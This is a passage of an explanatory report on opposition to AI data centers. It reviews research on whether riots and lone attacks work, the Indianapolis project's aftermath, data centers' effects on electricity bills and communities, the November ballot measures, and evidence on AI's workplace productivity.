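Very little of this applies directly to a lone attacker. Chenoweth and Stephan included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, and opponents of AI are not trying to overthrow the government. Their explanation is more useful here than their percentages. Many Americans are uneasy about AI but have never done anything about it, and a movement would have trouble recruiting them if it looked dangerous.

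### Evidence from protests and riots

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Wasow found that peaceful protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, drew newspaper coverage of civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern moved toward crime and disorder. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted by 1.6 to 2.5 percent toward the Democrats in presidential elections.

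Showing that riots changed votes is difficult because the places that had riots differed from the rest in many other ways. Wasow used rainfall to get around this. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. April rain should have no effect of its own on how people vote in November, so if white voters in drier areas later moved further toward the Republicans, the riots were probably the reason. Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, which was probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. The range is wide, and because rain falls on whole regions at a time, the method can't rule out every other difference between wet and dry places.

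Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands reached a different result in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019). They studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than 50 people died. About a month later, Californians voted on spending for public schools and for universities, as they had in 1990.

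The researchers used support for university spending as a baseline because the riot had less to do with universities. Compared with that baseline, support for public school spending rose markedly in the Los Angeles area. This seems to be mainly because the riot brought more liberal Black and white voters into politics, rather than because it changed people's minds. Many of the newly mobilized voters were still active more than a decade later.

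Both studies may be right. Wasow looked at a national election in which many white voters saw the riots from a distance, through news about disorder. Enos and colleagues looked at a local vote in a liberal area where people knew what the rioters were angry about. A riot can help a cause among people who already sympathize and harm it among everyone else, so the result depends partly on who votes.

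The same distinction would matter for AI, except that a riot involves thousands of people and a firebombing may involve one. A riot's size is evidence that many people share the grievance, and politicians can try to win their votes. But a man who acts alone represents only himself, and his possible psychosis gives everyone else an easy reason to ignore his manifesto.

### What attacks by a few people achieve

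Research on small groups and lone attackers gives less reason to think violence works. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none. Abrahms argues that this is because the public tends to assume that people who kill civilians want to destroy its society, whatever they actually demand.

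Killing a national leader can change how a country is governed. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassination attempts on national leaders with failed ones, reasoning that whether a bullet hits is largely a matter of luck. After an autocrat was assassinated, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect, presumably because democracies have rules for replacing them. A company with a board, other senior executives and several eager competitors resembles a democracy in this one respect.

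The most relevant study may be *Aftershocks* (2011), by Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer, on attacks against American abortion clinics. Opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 acts of extreme violence against providers between 1973 and 2003. The attacks reduced abortion services in the areas where they happened, but many women traveled elsewhere, so the overall effect was much smaller.

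Intimidation can therefore work locally, which the article's blanket statement leaves out. Moving a data center 50 miles away would satisfy an attacker who only wants it out of the neighborhood, but it would achieve nothing for one who fears extinction, because a model trained in Texas is as dangerous as one trained in Indiana. By this reasoning, Moreno-Gama's alleged attack had almost no chance of achieving the aims in his own document.

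The Indianapolis shooting had a better chance of changing something, because its target was one local official whose vote counted. It could also have led councilors elsewhere to decide that supporting a data center wasn't worth the risk, an effect that no public record would show.

### What happened to the Luddites

People who fear new machines often hear that the Luddites tried violence and lost. The Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The movement soon spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. They mostly attacked property, and they often spared the machines of employers who paid the customary rates.

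Parliament responded to the Luddites by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. That April, Luddites shot dead William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner who had boasted of his hostility to them. The authorities hanged three men for the murder in January 1813 and another 14 in York the same month for other Luddite crimes. Mill owners kept using the machines, and within a generation the wool finishers' trade had almost disappeared.

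Some historians, however, think machine-breaking was sometimes effective. Eric Hobsbawm called it "collective bargaining by riot" in a 1952 essay, because unions were illegal and workers had few other ways to put pressure on employers. Some Nottinghamshire employers did raise wages for a while. Hobsbawm and George Rudé later argued that the farm laborers who smashed threshing machines across southern England in 1830 slowed the machines' spread considerably. But the courts transported hundreds of the laborers to Australia.

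Both movements had broad support in their communities, so soldiers struggled to find informers. Breaking a threshing machine also hurt a farmer who might not be able to afford another, whereas an AI company can restore its model from a copy. American workers in 2026 can join unions, vote and sue, so Hobsbawm's excuse for the Luddites doesn't apply to them.

### What became of the Indianapolis project

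The shooting did not stop the data center. The city's Metropolitan Development Commission had approved the project on April 1, five days before the attack, and on May 4 the City-County Council approved the rezoning the project needed. Councilor Jesse Brown moved to delay the vote so that the council would have to hold a public hearing first, but the motion failed.

Opponents continued to use legal means. Several residents and the Hoosier Environmental Council asked a court on May 1 to review the commission's decision, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors in April to expect opposition at the next election.

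The council then turned against new data centers in general. At the May meeting it passed a nonbinding resolution, also from Brown, urging the commission to suspend approvals for the most disruptive projects. In August it voted 23 to 1 for a temporary ban, and people in the public seats cheered (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*).

Metrobloks was still seeking a tax break in October, when it was offering \$22.5 million in community investments as part of a proposed \$56 million tax package, according to Benson (2026), in *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers*. Many residents said they still didn't want the project, and the head of one neighborhood group said she had considered moving away. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026) reported that the tax break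 was still undecided on December 3. It put the value at \$183 million without explaining the difference from the \$56 million figure.

Across town, a \$2 billion project ran into more trouble, though it had not been the target of a shooting. The developer, DC Blox, withdrew its request for \$113 million in tax breaks on December 2, five days before the council was due to vote. A council committee had already recommended refusing the request, and the project's main supporter on the council told Fenwick (2026), in *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*, that he saw "no path forward on votes". Only DC Blox gave anything up, and it did so when it lacked the votes, while the project Gibson supported got its rezoning within a month of the shooting. Two projects in one city can't settle whether violence works, and DC Blox may still build without the tax breaks.

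## Why do data centers draw so much opposition?

In Indianapolis, as elsewhere, disputes over data centers have mostly been about power, noise, water and tax breaks. Only some of the residents' complaints are well founded. Higher electricity bills matter most because they affect people who live nowhere near a data center. The New Republic gave a number only for this effect, a projected rise of up to 25 percent in Virginia's residential electricity rates by 2030.

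### How a data center can raise other people's bills

In most of the United States, private companies supply electricity and a state commission controls what they charge. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charity Google.org, describes how this works. The commission allows the utility a percentage return on the value of its power plants, lines and substations, adds running costs such as fuel and maintenance, and divides the total among households, shops and industry.

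A big new customer, such as a data center, raises a utility's total costs because the utility has to generate more power and may have to build plants and lines. But the customer also helps pay those costs, so other people's bills can rise or fall.

Suppose a utility spends \$1.5 billion a year to sell 10 million megawatt-hours, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays \$150. Then a data center opens and uses 2 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as about 167,000 such households. If the utility has spare plants and wires, each extra megawatt-hour might cost it \$60, mostly for fuel. If it has to build new ones, each might cost \$240.

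| Situation | Extra cost per year | Data center pays | Household pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | none | nothing | \$150 |
| Spare capacity, one rate for everyone | \$120 million | \$270 million | \$135 |
| New plants and lines, one rate for everyone | \$480 million | \$330 million | \$165 |
| New plants and lines, data center pays its full cost | \$480 million | \$480 million | \$150 |
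| Data center closes, \$300 million a year still owed for the plants and lines | \$300 million | nothing | \$180 |

If everyone pays the same rate, the new average price is (*C* + *cq*)/(*Q* + *q*), where *C* is the utility's old total cost, *Q* is its old sales, *q* is the data center's use, and *c* is the extra cost of each unit the data center uses. The average rises only if *c* is greater than the old average, *C*/*Q*, which is \$150 per megawatt-hour in this example.

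Once the utility has built the expensive plants, the household pays \$150, \$165 or \$180 depending on how the commission divides the cost and whether the data center stays. Charging a data center its full cost is hard. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize a critical report's argument that utilities charge a data center for the substation at its gate but classify a new transmission line farther away as a reliability upgrade that everyone pays for. Utilities earn a return on whatever they build, so they have little reason to build less. Some also give data centers discounts in confidential contracts that consumer advocates can't check.

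One analysis in the review found that utilities charged customers in seven states \$4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers. All seven are in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia.

### Paying for data centers that don't exist yet

Data centers can also raise bills before they use any power. PJM holds auctions in which power companies offer to have supply ready in a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, then pays every accepted company the same price. When supply is tight, a little extra demand raises the price for all of it, including the part that serves homes.

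The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) shows that the capacity price rose from \$28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to \$269.92 for the year after. Prices in the next three auctions were between \$325 and \$334, and only a temporary cap kept them from going higher. The most recent auction, in July 2026, reached the cap and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the supply PJM's reliability standard requires (PJM, 2026).

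PJM's independent market monitor estimates that existing and expected data centers added \$10.48 to each megawatt-hour of wholesale power from January through July, or 9 percent of the price, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses one megawatt-hour a month would pay about \$10 more if its utility passed on the whole amount. The estimate leaves out effects on transmission costs and on the price of the electricity itself, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower for some customers, since utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price for everything.

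Utility Dive reports that data centers accounted for \$6.5 billion of the \$16.4 billion total cost of the December 2025 auction, including \$6.2 billion for ones that developers had not yet built. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for supply that nobody needed.

Data centers are only one reason for higher bills. Wholesale power in PJM cost about \$37 per megawatt-hour more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, a 46 percent increase. The monitor's \$10.48 would explain less than a third of that increase, even if the full \$10.48 were new. Elsewhere, Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute much of the increase in rates to storms, wildfires, natural gas prices and the replacement of old equipment.

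### Where the 25 percent came from

The New Republic named no study for its Virginia figure, but the number and date match a projection by Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues in *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (2025). The researchers, working on a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and North Carolina State University, used a computer model to find the cheapest way to supply the country's electricity through 2030. They projected that growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise wholesale generation costs by 8 percent nationally and by more than 25 percent in Central and Northern Virginia, the largest increase in any region.

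In the model, Virginia's costs rise largely because more than 25 gigawatts of old coal plants that would otherwise be on track to close keep running, mainly to supply data centers. The region needs another 100 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030. These plants are expensive to run, but building new gas or nuclear plants would cost even more in the short run. Wade and colleagues assumed that electricity demand would grow by 23 percent a year for data centers and 30 percent for cryptocurrency, and that federal support for clean energy under the Inflation Reduction Act would continue.

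The 25 percent figure refers to the cost of generating power, which is only part of a household's bill. If generation makes up half of the bill, a 25 percent rise in its cost adds 12.5 percent to the total. The figure also compares a future with the growth in demand to one without it, so it doesn't predict how much more a Virginian will pay in 2030 than today.

Each retelling changed the claim a little. Carnegie Mellon University announced the paper with a headline about "electricity bills" and changed "more than 25%" to "as much as 25%". Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) also referred to bills, but limited the increase to northern Virginia. The New Republic presented the claim as a projection for residential rates across Virginia.

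The same research team has since published a much wider range. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026), which announced a journal article of May 12, gives a national increase of 6 to 29 percent, reaching 57 percent in some regions. Virginia has one of the largest increases, but it would be smaller if developers spread their projects more evenly around the country. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what natural gas or new gas turbines will cost. These figures are also for wholesale prices, although the university's headline refers to power bills.

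*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, is a better guide to household bills. It estimates that a typical residential customer of Dominion Energy could pay an extra \$14 to \$37 a month for generation and transmission by 2040, not counting inflation. That would add roughly 10 to 28 percent to a \$134 bill, the cost of 1,000 kilowatt-hours at Dominion's 2023 residential rate. The New Republic's 25 percent is therefore possible, but it is near the top of JLARC's range and is for a date ten years earlier.

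### When new demand lowers rates

The New Republic also wrote that the building boom "has had significant effects" on local electricity bills. In Virginia, the evidence up to 2024 suggests otherwise. An independent study of the state's rates, commissioned by JLARC, found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them.

The consulting firm E3 (2026), which had modeled Virginia's grid for JLARC, later estimated what Dominion's households would have paid in 2023 without data centers. The actual rate of 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour was lower than the rate in 98 percent of the 2,187 scenarios it modeled. The data center developer CloudHQ paid for the study, which is a reason for caution. The benefit was also small. Even the highest modeled rate, 13.8 cents, would have added only \$4 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

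Other states had similar experiences. In a review, Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices generally rose less, or fell after inflation, in states where demand grew faster. Utilities were spending mostly to replace old poles and wires, which they would have done anyway, and higher sales spread that cost over more electricity. One study in the review estimated that a typical 100-megawatt data center paid \$3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve, money that can reduce other customers' rates.

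These benefits depend on spare capacity, as in the second row of the table, and on the data center paying at least the extra cost it causes. PJM now has too little capacity. Its high auction prices began to apply in mid-2025, and that year Virginia's average price rose faster than inflation for the first time in several years. The studies of 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to 2030, even if they are accurate.

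Virginia has tried to protect households with a new class of rates for very large users. Starting in January 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generation, whether or not they use it, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. This should reduce the risk that a data center's neighbors will have to pay for a power plant built to serve it. It does much less to limit capacity prices, which PJM sets for the whole region. Some companies, including Microsoft, have promised to cover such costs themselves.

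### Water, noise, land, taxes and jobs

JLARC found little support for the common complaint about water. Most data centers in Virginia use as much water as a large office building or less, and some use less than a typical household, though a few use far more. The amount depends heavily on the cooling system. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) is generally sympathetic to the opponents but also says that complaints about water have often been overstated. Virginia has plenty of water, though, and the same building could be a much bigger problem in the Nevada desert or in a town that depends on limited groundwater.

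Noise is a more serious problem for people who live close enough to hear it. Data centers hum at a low frequency all day and night. The hum isn't loud enough to damage hearing and rarely breaks local noise rules, which towns wrote with parties and barking dogs in mind, but some residents told JLARC's researchers that it affects their well-being. Platformer lists insomnia, headaches and anxiety among the effects. JLARC says a large majority of data centers cause no noise complaints, because of their location or design.

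Local governments largely determine whether neighbors hear a data center's hum. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, although JLARC considers data centers largely incompatible with residential areas. Some zoning rules didn't treat data centers as industrial buildings, some placed industrial zones next to houses, and in other cases elected officials granted exceptions.

Pollution from backup generators is a smaller issue, at least regionally. Nearly all data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, but operators run them mostly for maintenance tests. In Northern Virginia, these generators produce less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions. That regional figure is a poor guide to air quality near the data centers, which the state was still studying when JLARC published its report.

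Tax breaks for data centers cost states a lot of revenue. Virginia doesn't charge sales tax on the computers and cooling equipment that large data centers buy, which saved the industry \$928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Most of the states that compete with Virginia offer something similar, and companies told JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, that the exemption matters when they decide where to build. Counties and cities can still gain revenue because they tax the buildings and equipment separately. Data centers provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with the most mature markets. So a resident who says the state is giving money away and a county official who says a project will pay for schools may both be right.

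Data centers create few permanent jobs for what they cost to build. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but usually lasts only 12 to 18 months. JLARC credits the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but most come from construction and last only as long as developers keep building. Before the attack on his home, Ron Gibson told a planning meeting in Indianapolis that the Metrobloks project would create 300 jobs over three years. The audience kept booing, according to *AI populism's warning shots*.

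### How much have opponents stopped?

Most Americans don't want a data center nearby. Platformer cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent somewhat or strongly opposed having one in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. In Ohio, 71 percent favored a temporary ban on building new data centers, according to an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

The usual estimate of what this opposition has achieved is that 48 projects worth more than \$150 billion were "blocked or delayed" in 2025, a figure Axios took from CNBC in April. The dollar amount comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which counted at least \$156 billion across projects with a published value. S&P Global describes Data Center Watch as an initiative of 10a Labs, an AI security firm. Data Center Watch sells a more detailed version of its findings, so it has some interest in the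 risk looking large.

The "blocked or delayed" total combines projects that developers abandoned with projects that may still be built in full, for example after a six-month wait for a zoning vote. Because it counts the full value of both, it measures how much investment was disrupted, not how much the country lost. Data Center Watch also says the disruptions came "amid" opposition, moratoria and lawsuits, so some may have had other causes, such as a developer being unable to get enough power.

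The number of blocked or delayed data center projects grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75, worth about \$130 billion, in the first three months. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Developers were also proposing far more data centers than before, so some increase would have been likely even if towns had not become more hostile.

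Opponents have won some clear victories. In Festus, the Missouri town that voted out half its council, the \$6 billion project was dead by late April. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a referendum to restrict future data centers passed by about two to one that month, as Katzenberger reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). It came too late to affect a 1.3-gigawatt data center for Oracle and OpenAI already under construction there, and business groups challenged the result in court. In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers permanently, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

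Maine's bill for a statewide halt advanced in April. In November, Maine voters approved three six-month local moratoria and one partial ban, which suggests that their towns were not already under a statewide halt.

### The ballot measures of November 3

Those votes in Maine were among 41 on data centers across ten states on midterm election day. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta's list shows that 13 of the measures would have favored data centers or expressed support for them, and voters rejected all 13. This contradicts a less detailed CNBC report, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), that all 41 would have restricted construction.

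Voters approved 27 measures against data centers. Five were complete bans and 12 were partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centers. The rest included the three moratoria, new zoning rules, and requirements for a public vote on certain projects. In Perry, Ohio, developers who want certain tax breaks must now give the community a financial guarantee.

Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require a review of certain developments, including data centers. Bloomberg's headline called Harwood the only town to vote "in favor of data centers", but that overstates what the vote showed, since a person can think a review is unnecessary without wanting a data center.

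Forty out of 41 is a lopsided result, but the places that voted are not a representative sample of the country. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and four of those were in the town of Wilmington, where voters refused to rezone residential land for industry. Many measures were on the ballot because residents had already organized against a project. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, including all seven in Illinois.

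The industry lost even when the question was favorable to it. In Boulder City, Nevada, voters rejected a measure that would only have added data centers to the permitted uses of one area of land. The six local measures earlier in the year had also gone against the industry. Three more were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

### Is the opposition about AI?

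Many opponents talk about data centers the way people talk about a new highway or landfill. Egan, writing for Industrial Info Resources, a Texas firm that tracks industrial projects, compares the disputes to earlier ones over fracking, wind farms and transmission lines. People in those disputes also worried about land, water, noise and the price of power. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists nearly the same concerns among voters in November. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organizers have carried on for years.

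Some of the measures would also apply to a steel mill. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water a day, whether or not it is used for AI.

The polls also suggest that a good part of the opposition doesn't come from fear of AI. About half of adults told Pew in 2025 and 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 71 percent told Gallup they would oppose a data center in their area. Even if everyone in the first group were also in the second, about a fifth of adults would oppose a local data center without being mainly worried about AI. The actual share must be higher, because some people who worry about AI don't mind data centers.

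Platformer disagrees, and calls the fear of losing one's job to AI a primary reason for the opposition. It offers no survey of opponents, but the Gallup result makes the idea somewhat plausible. Fewer people object to a nuclear plant than to a data center, even though a nuclear plant is a huge industrial project with a frightening reputation. Dislike of AI could explain the difference, but so could the simpler fact that a nuclear plant supplies electricity and employs hundreds of people, while a data center uses electricity and employs a few dozen.

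Most opponents would probably fight any building this large and loud that used this much power, but AI makes them angrier and easier to recruit. AI may matter most to people with no stake in the site. Someone who lives 30 miles away won't hear the fans, but she may sign a petition because she dislikes AI. AI also weakens the usual argument for putting up with a nuisance. A town can accept the noise of a hospital's helicopters because everyone needs a hospital, but many Americans aren't convinced they need more AI.

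### Would blocked projects just move elsewhere?

The industry's standard reply, which Jasmine Sun's friends in AI also make, is that a moratorium only sends the data center somewhere else.

Many opponents would be satisfied even if a ban only moved a data center elsewhere, including a family that can't sleep because of the hum. Moving it does less for people who worry about their bills. A project that leaves Virginia for Ohio stays in the same capacity market, so it can still affect their bills. In the NC State model, spreading data centers around the country makes regional price spikes smaller but hardly changes the national average.

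The argument that a blocked data center will be built elsewhere is strongest against people who want to stop AI itself, because a model trained abroad can take the same jobs. But moving costs money and isn't always possible. JLARC notes that data centers need large, flat sites with access to power, which some economically distressed parts of Virginia lack, particularly in the southwest. If enough of the suitable places refuse, companies will at least have to wait longer and pay more.

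Sun answers that this misses the point, because people with no say over AI will use whatever leverage they have. Her answer fits people who oppose data centers because of AI better than it fits those who want a quiet street. She adds that the benefit to consumers as a whole is little comfort to an illustrator or a cab driver who is losing work. An illustrator in Monterey Park or Port Washington could vote on data centers, even though she has no say in what OpenAI trains its models to do.

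## Has AI delivered enough at work to justify its costs?

The New Republic suggested that people might put up with data centers and higher electricity bills if AI clearly improved the workplace or brought some other public benefit. By late 2026 AI was saving many workers time, but few companies could show that it had raised their output by much. The article was right that the benefits were hard to see in company results, though it misdescribed two of its three sources.

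### Who reported no effect?

The article cited *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research and written by thirteen outside economists, several of them from central banks. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and asked how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives chose one of five answers, from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent.

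According to the article, 80 percent of companies "that have begun actively using AI" reported no effect. But the "over 80%" that Yotzov and colleagues gave in the abstract of their paper's February version covered all firms, including those that don't use AI. In the March revision the figure was 89 percent.

A firm that doesn't use AI can hardly have gained from it, so the share of firms reporting no effect must be lower among users than among all firms. The table's fourth column estimates the share among users by assuming every non-user reported no effect. All figures are percentages.

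| | Use AI | No productivity effect, all firms | No effect, AI users (estimate) | Expected productivity gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | 91 | 88 | 2.3 |
| Britain | 71 | 89 | 85 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 65 | 91 | 86 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 59 | 79 | 64 | 0.9 |
| All four | 69 | 89 | 84 | 1.4 |

The article's number was about right for AI users but probably too low for American users. The average gain across all firms was only 0.29 percent over three years.

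The article left out the same executives' forecast of a 1.4 percent gain over the following three years, about five times what they had seen so far. American executives were the most optimistic. There is reason to discount these forecasts somewhat. When Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' past sales forecasts with actual sales, each extra point of predicted growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. The effect of a new technology is presumably harder to predict than next year's sales.

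### Did 95 percent of AI pilots fail?

The article's MIT figure is much weaker. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) published it in *The GenAI Divide*, a report for MIT NANDA, which develops ways for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to work together. From January to June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

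Sixty percent of the organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into full use. The other 95 percent are the supposed failures, but most of them never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects to counting organizations that never tried a tool as failures, and points out that about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded.

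Challapally and colleagues make the mistake themselves when they call 95 percent a "failure rate" and say in their summary that 95 percent of organizations are getting "zero return". The number became famous through a Fortune newsletter, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), whose headline said that 95 percent of pilots were failing. The New Republic repeated that claim eight months later.

A project also had to do very well to count as a success. Users or executives had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A second definition from the report, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, required measurable targets and a return measured after six months. As BigDATAwire notes, a pilot that did some good without a lasting gain in profit counted as a failure.

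Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says no data supports the report's 95 percent figure. Wiblin suspects that the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, in which case it represents two or three organizations. If three of 52 succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent. Wiblin's figure of a quarter would then depend on two or three successes among about ten pilots, making it no more reliable than the number he criticizes.

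He also objects that all four authors worked on AI agents and didn't disclose a conflict of interest. Their report attributes the failures to tools that can't learn or remember, recommends agents that can, and names NANDA as part of the solution. 80,000 Hours has a stake too, since it encourages people to work on the dangers of powerful AI and would be in an awkward position if AI were mostly hype, but anyone can check his arithmetic against the report.

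The New Republic also omitted the report's better news. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better than custom tools, and nearly 40 percent of organizations reported deploying them. At more than 90 percent of the companies, workers regularly used their own AI tools for work, often without permission. Challapally and colleagues played this down because it helped individuals more than profits.

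A larger disappointment is still plausible. In the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026*, 45 percent of executives said their AI projects had fallen short of expectations, and 46 percent said they had met them. Those results are mediocre, but far better than a 95 percent failure rate.

### How adoption targets distort a company's numbers

Han-Chung Lee's post *The AI Great Leap Forward*, reprinted in the online digest Fred Talks (2026), makes an argument but presents no data of its own. Lee compares companies' orders to adopt AI with Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign, when Chinese provinces competed to report impossible harvests. In Lee's version, one team tells management that AI has cut development time by 40 percent, so the next team claims 60 percent. A third says it has automated 80 percent of its analysts' work, though it employs as many analysts as before. Nobody asks how the teams measured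 these figures, and the board invests more.

Lee's explanation is Goodhart's Law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a company tracks how much of its code AI writes. At first the share may be a fair guide to whether AI is useful, because programmers use it where it helps. Then managers announce that everyone must reach 80 percent. A programmer can meet the target by accepting long-winded code she would once have trimmed, and by having AI write code she could have written faster herself.

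A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. Reworked reports that the workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in a month before the leaderboard came down. That is about 700 million per worker, far more than anyone could read, and the total doesn't measure what Meta got from using them.

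In a case study published by the University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2026), a company set its staff a quota of 200 AI queries. Use rose immediately, but some employees met the quota with queries that had little to do with their jobs. Those queries were associated with lost sales, while work-related queries were associated with better performance. A manager who looked only at the total might have concluded that AI was bad for sales, so a quota can also hide a real benefit.

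A company that counts the extra code AI produces will similarly overstate its gain if it ignores the work of repairing that code. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 300,000 code changes written by AI, in which over 15 percent introduced at least one quality problem. Nearly a quarter of those problems were still there long afterward.

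Lee's criticism is persuasive for figures that companies produce about themselves, but it doesn't apply to experiments in which outsiders decide who may use AI and then measure the work.

### Controlled studies of productivity

Several such experiments have found large gains on particular tasks. In a 2023 study, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing assignments and let a random half use ChatGPT. That group took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks.

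The best-known contrary result is from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. According to State of AI's *Are Your AI Metrics Real?*, the programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they were 19 percent slower. They spent more time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the output than they saved by using AI.

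METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it used models far weaker than those of late 2026. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers took about 4 percent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slight slowdown.

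METR thought the real gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures AI's effect only on the remaining tasks. METR decided to redesign the study.

METR's first trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed, which matters because so much of the newer evidence is self-reported. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech report that 637 American and British scientists thought AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Google sells AI, and nobody timed the scientists. Even so, nearly half of them use AI every day, so an error as large as the one in METR's trial would be surprising.

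In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a contractor would.

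The value of an 82 percent score depends on how easily a colleague can find and fix what is missing or wrong. If she can do so quickly, the model has done most of the job, but if she has to redo the analysis to find the problem, it has saved her almost no work.

### Why capable models have had small measured effects

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week and American employees for about 1.8. If AI doubled what an employee got done in those 1.8 hours, her output over a 40-hour week would rise by only 4.5 percent. But use is growing, and among senior British executives it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

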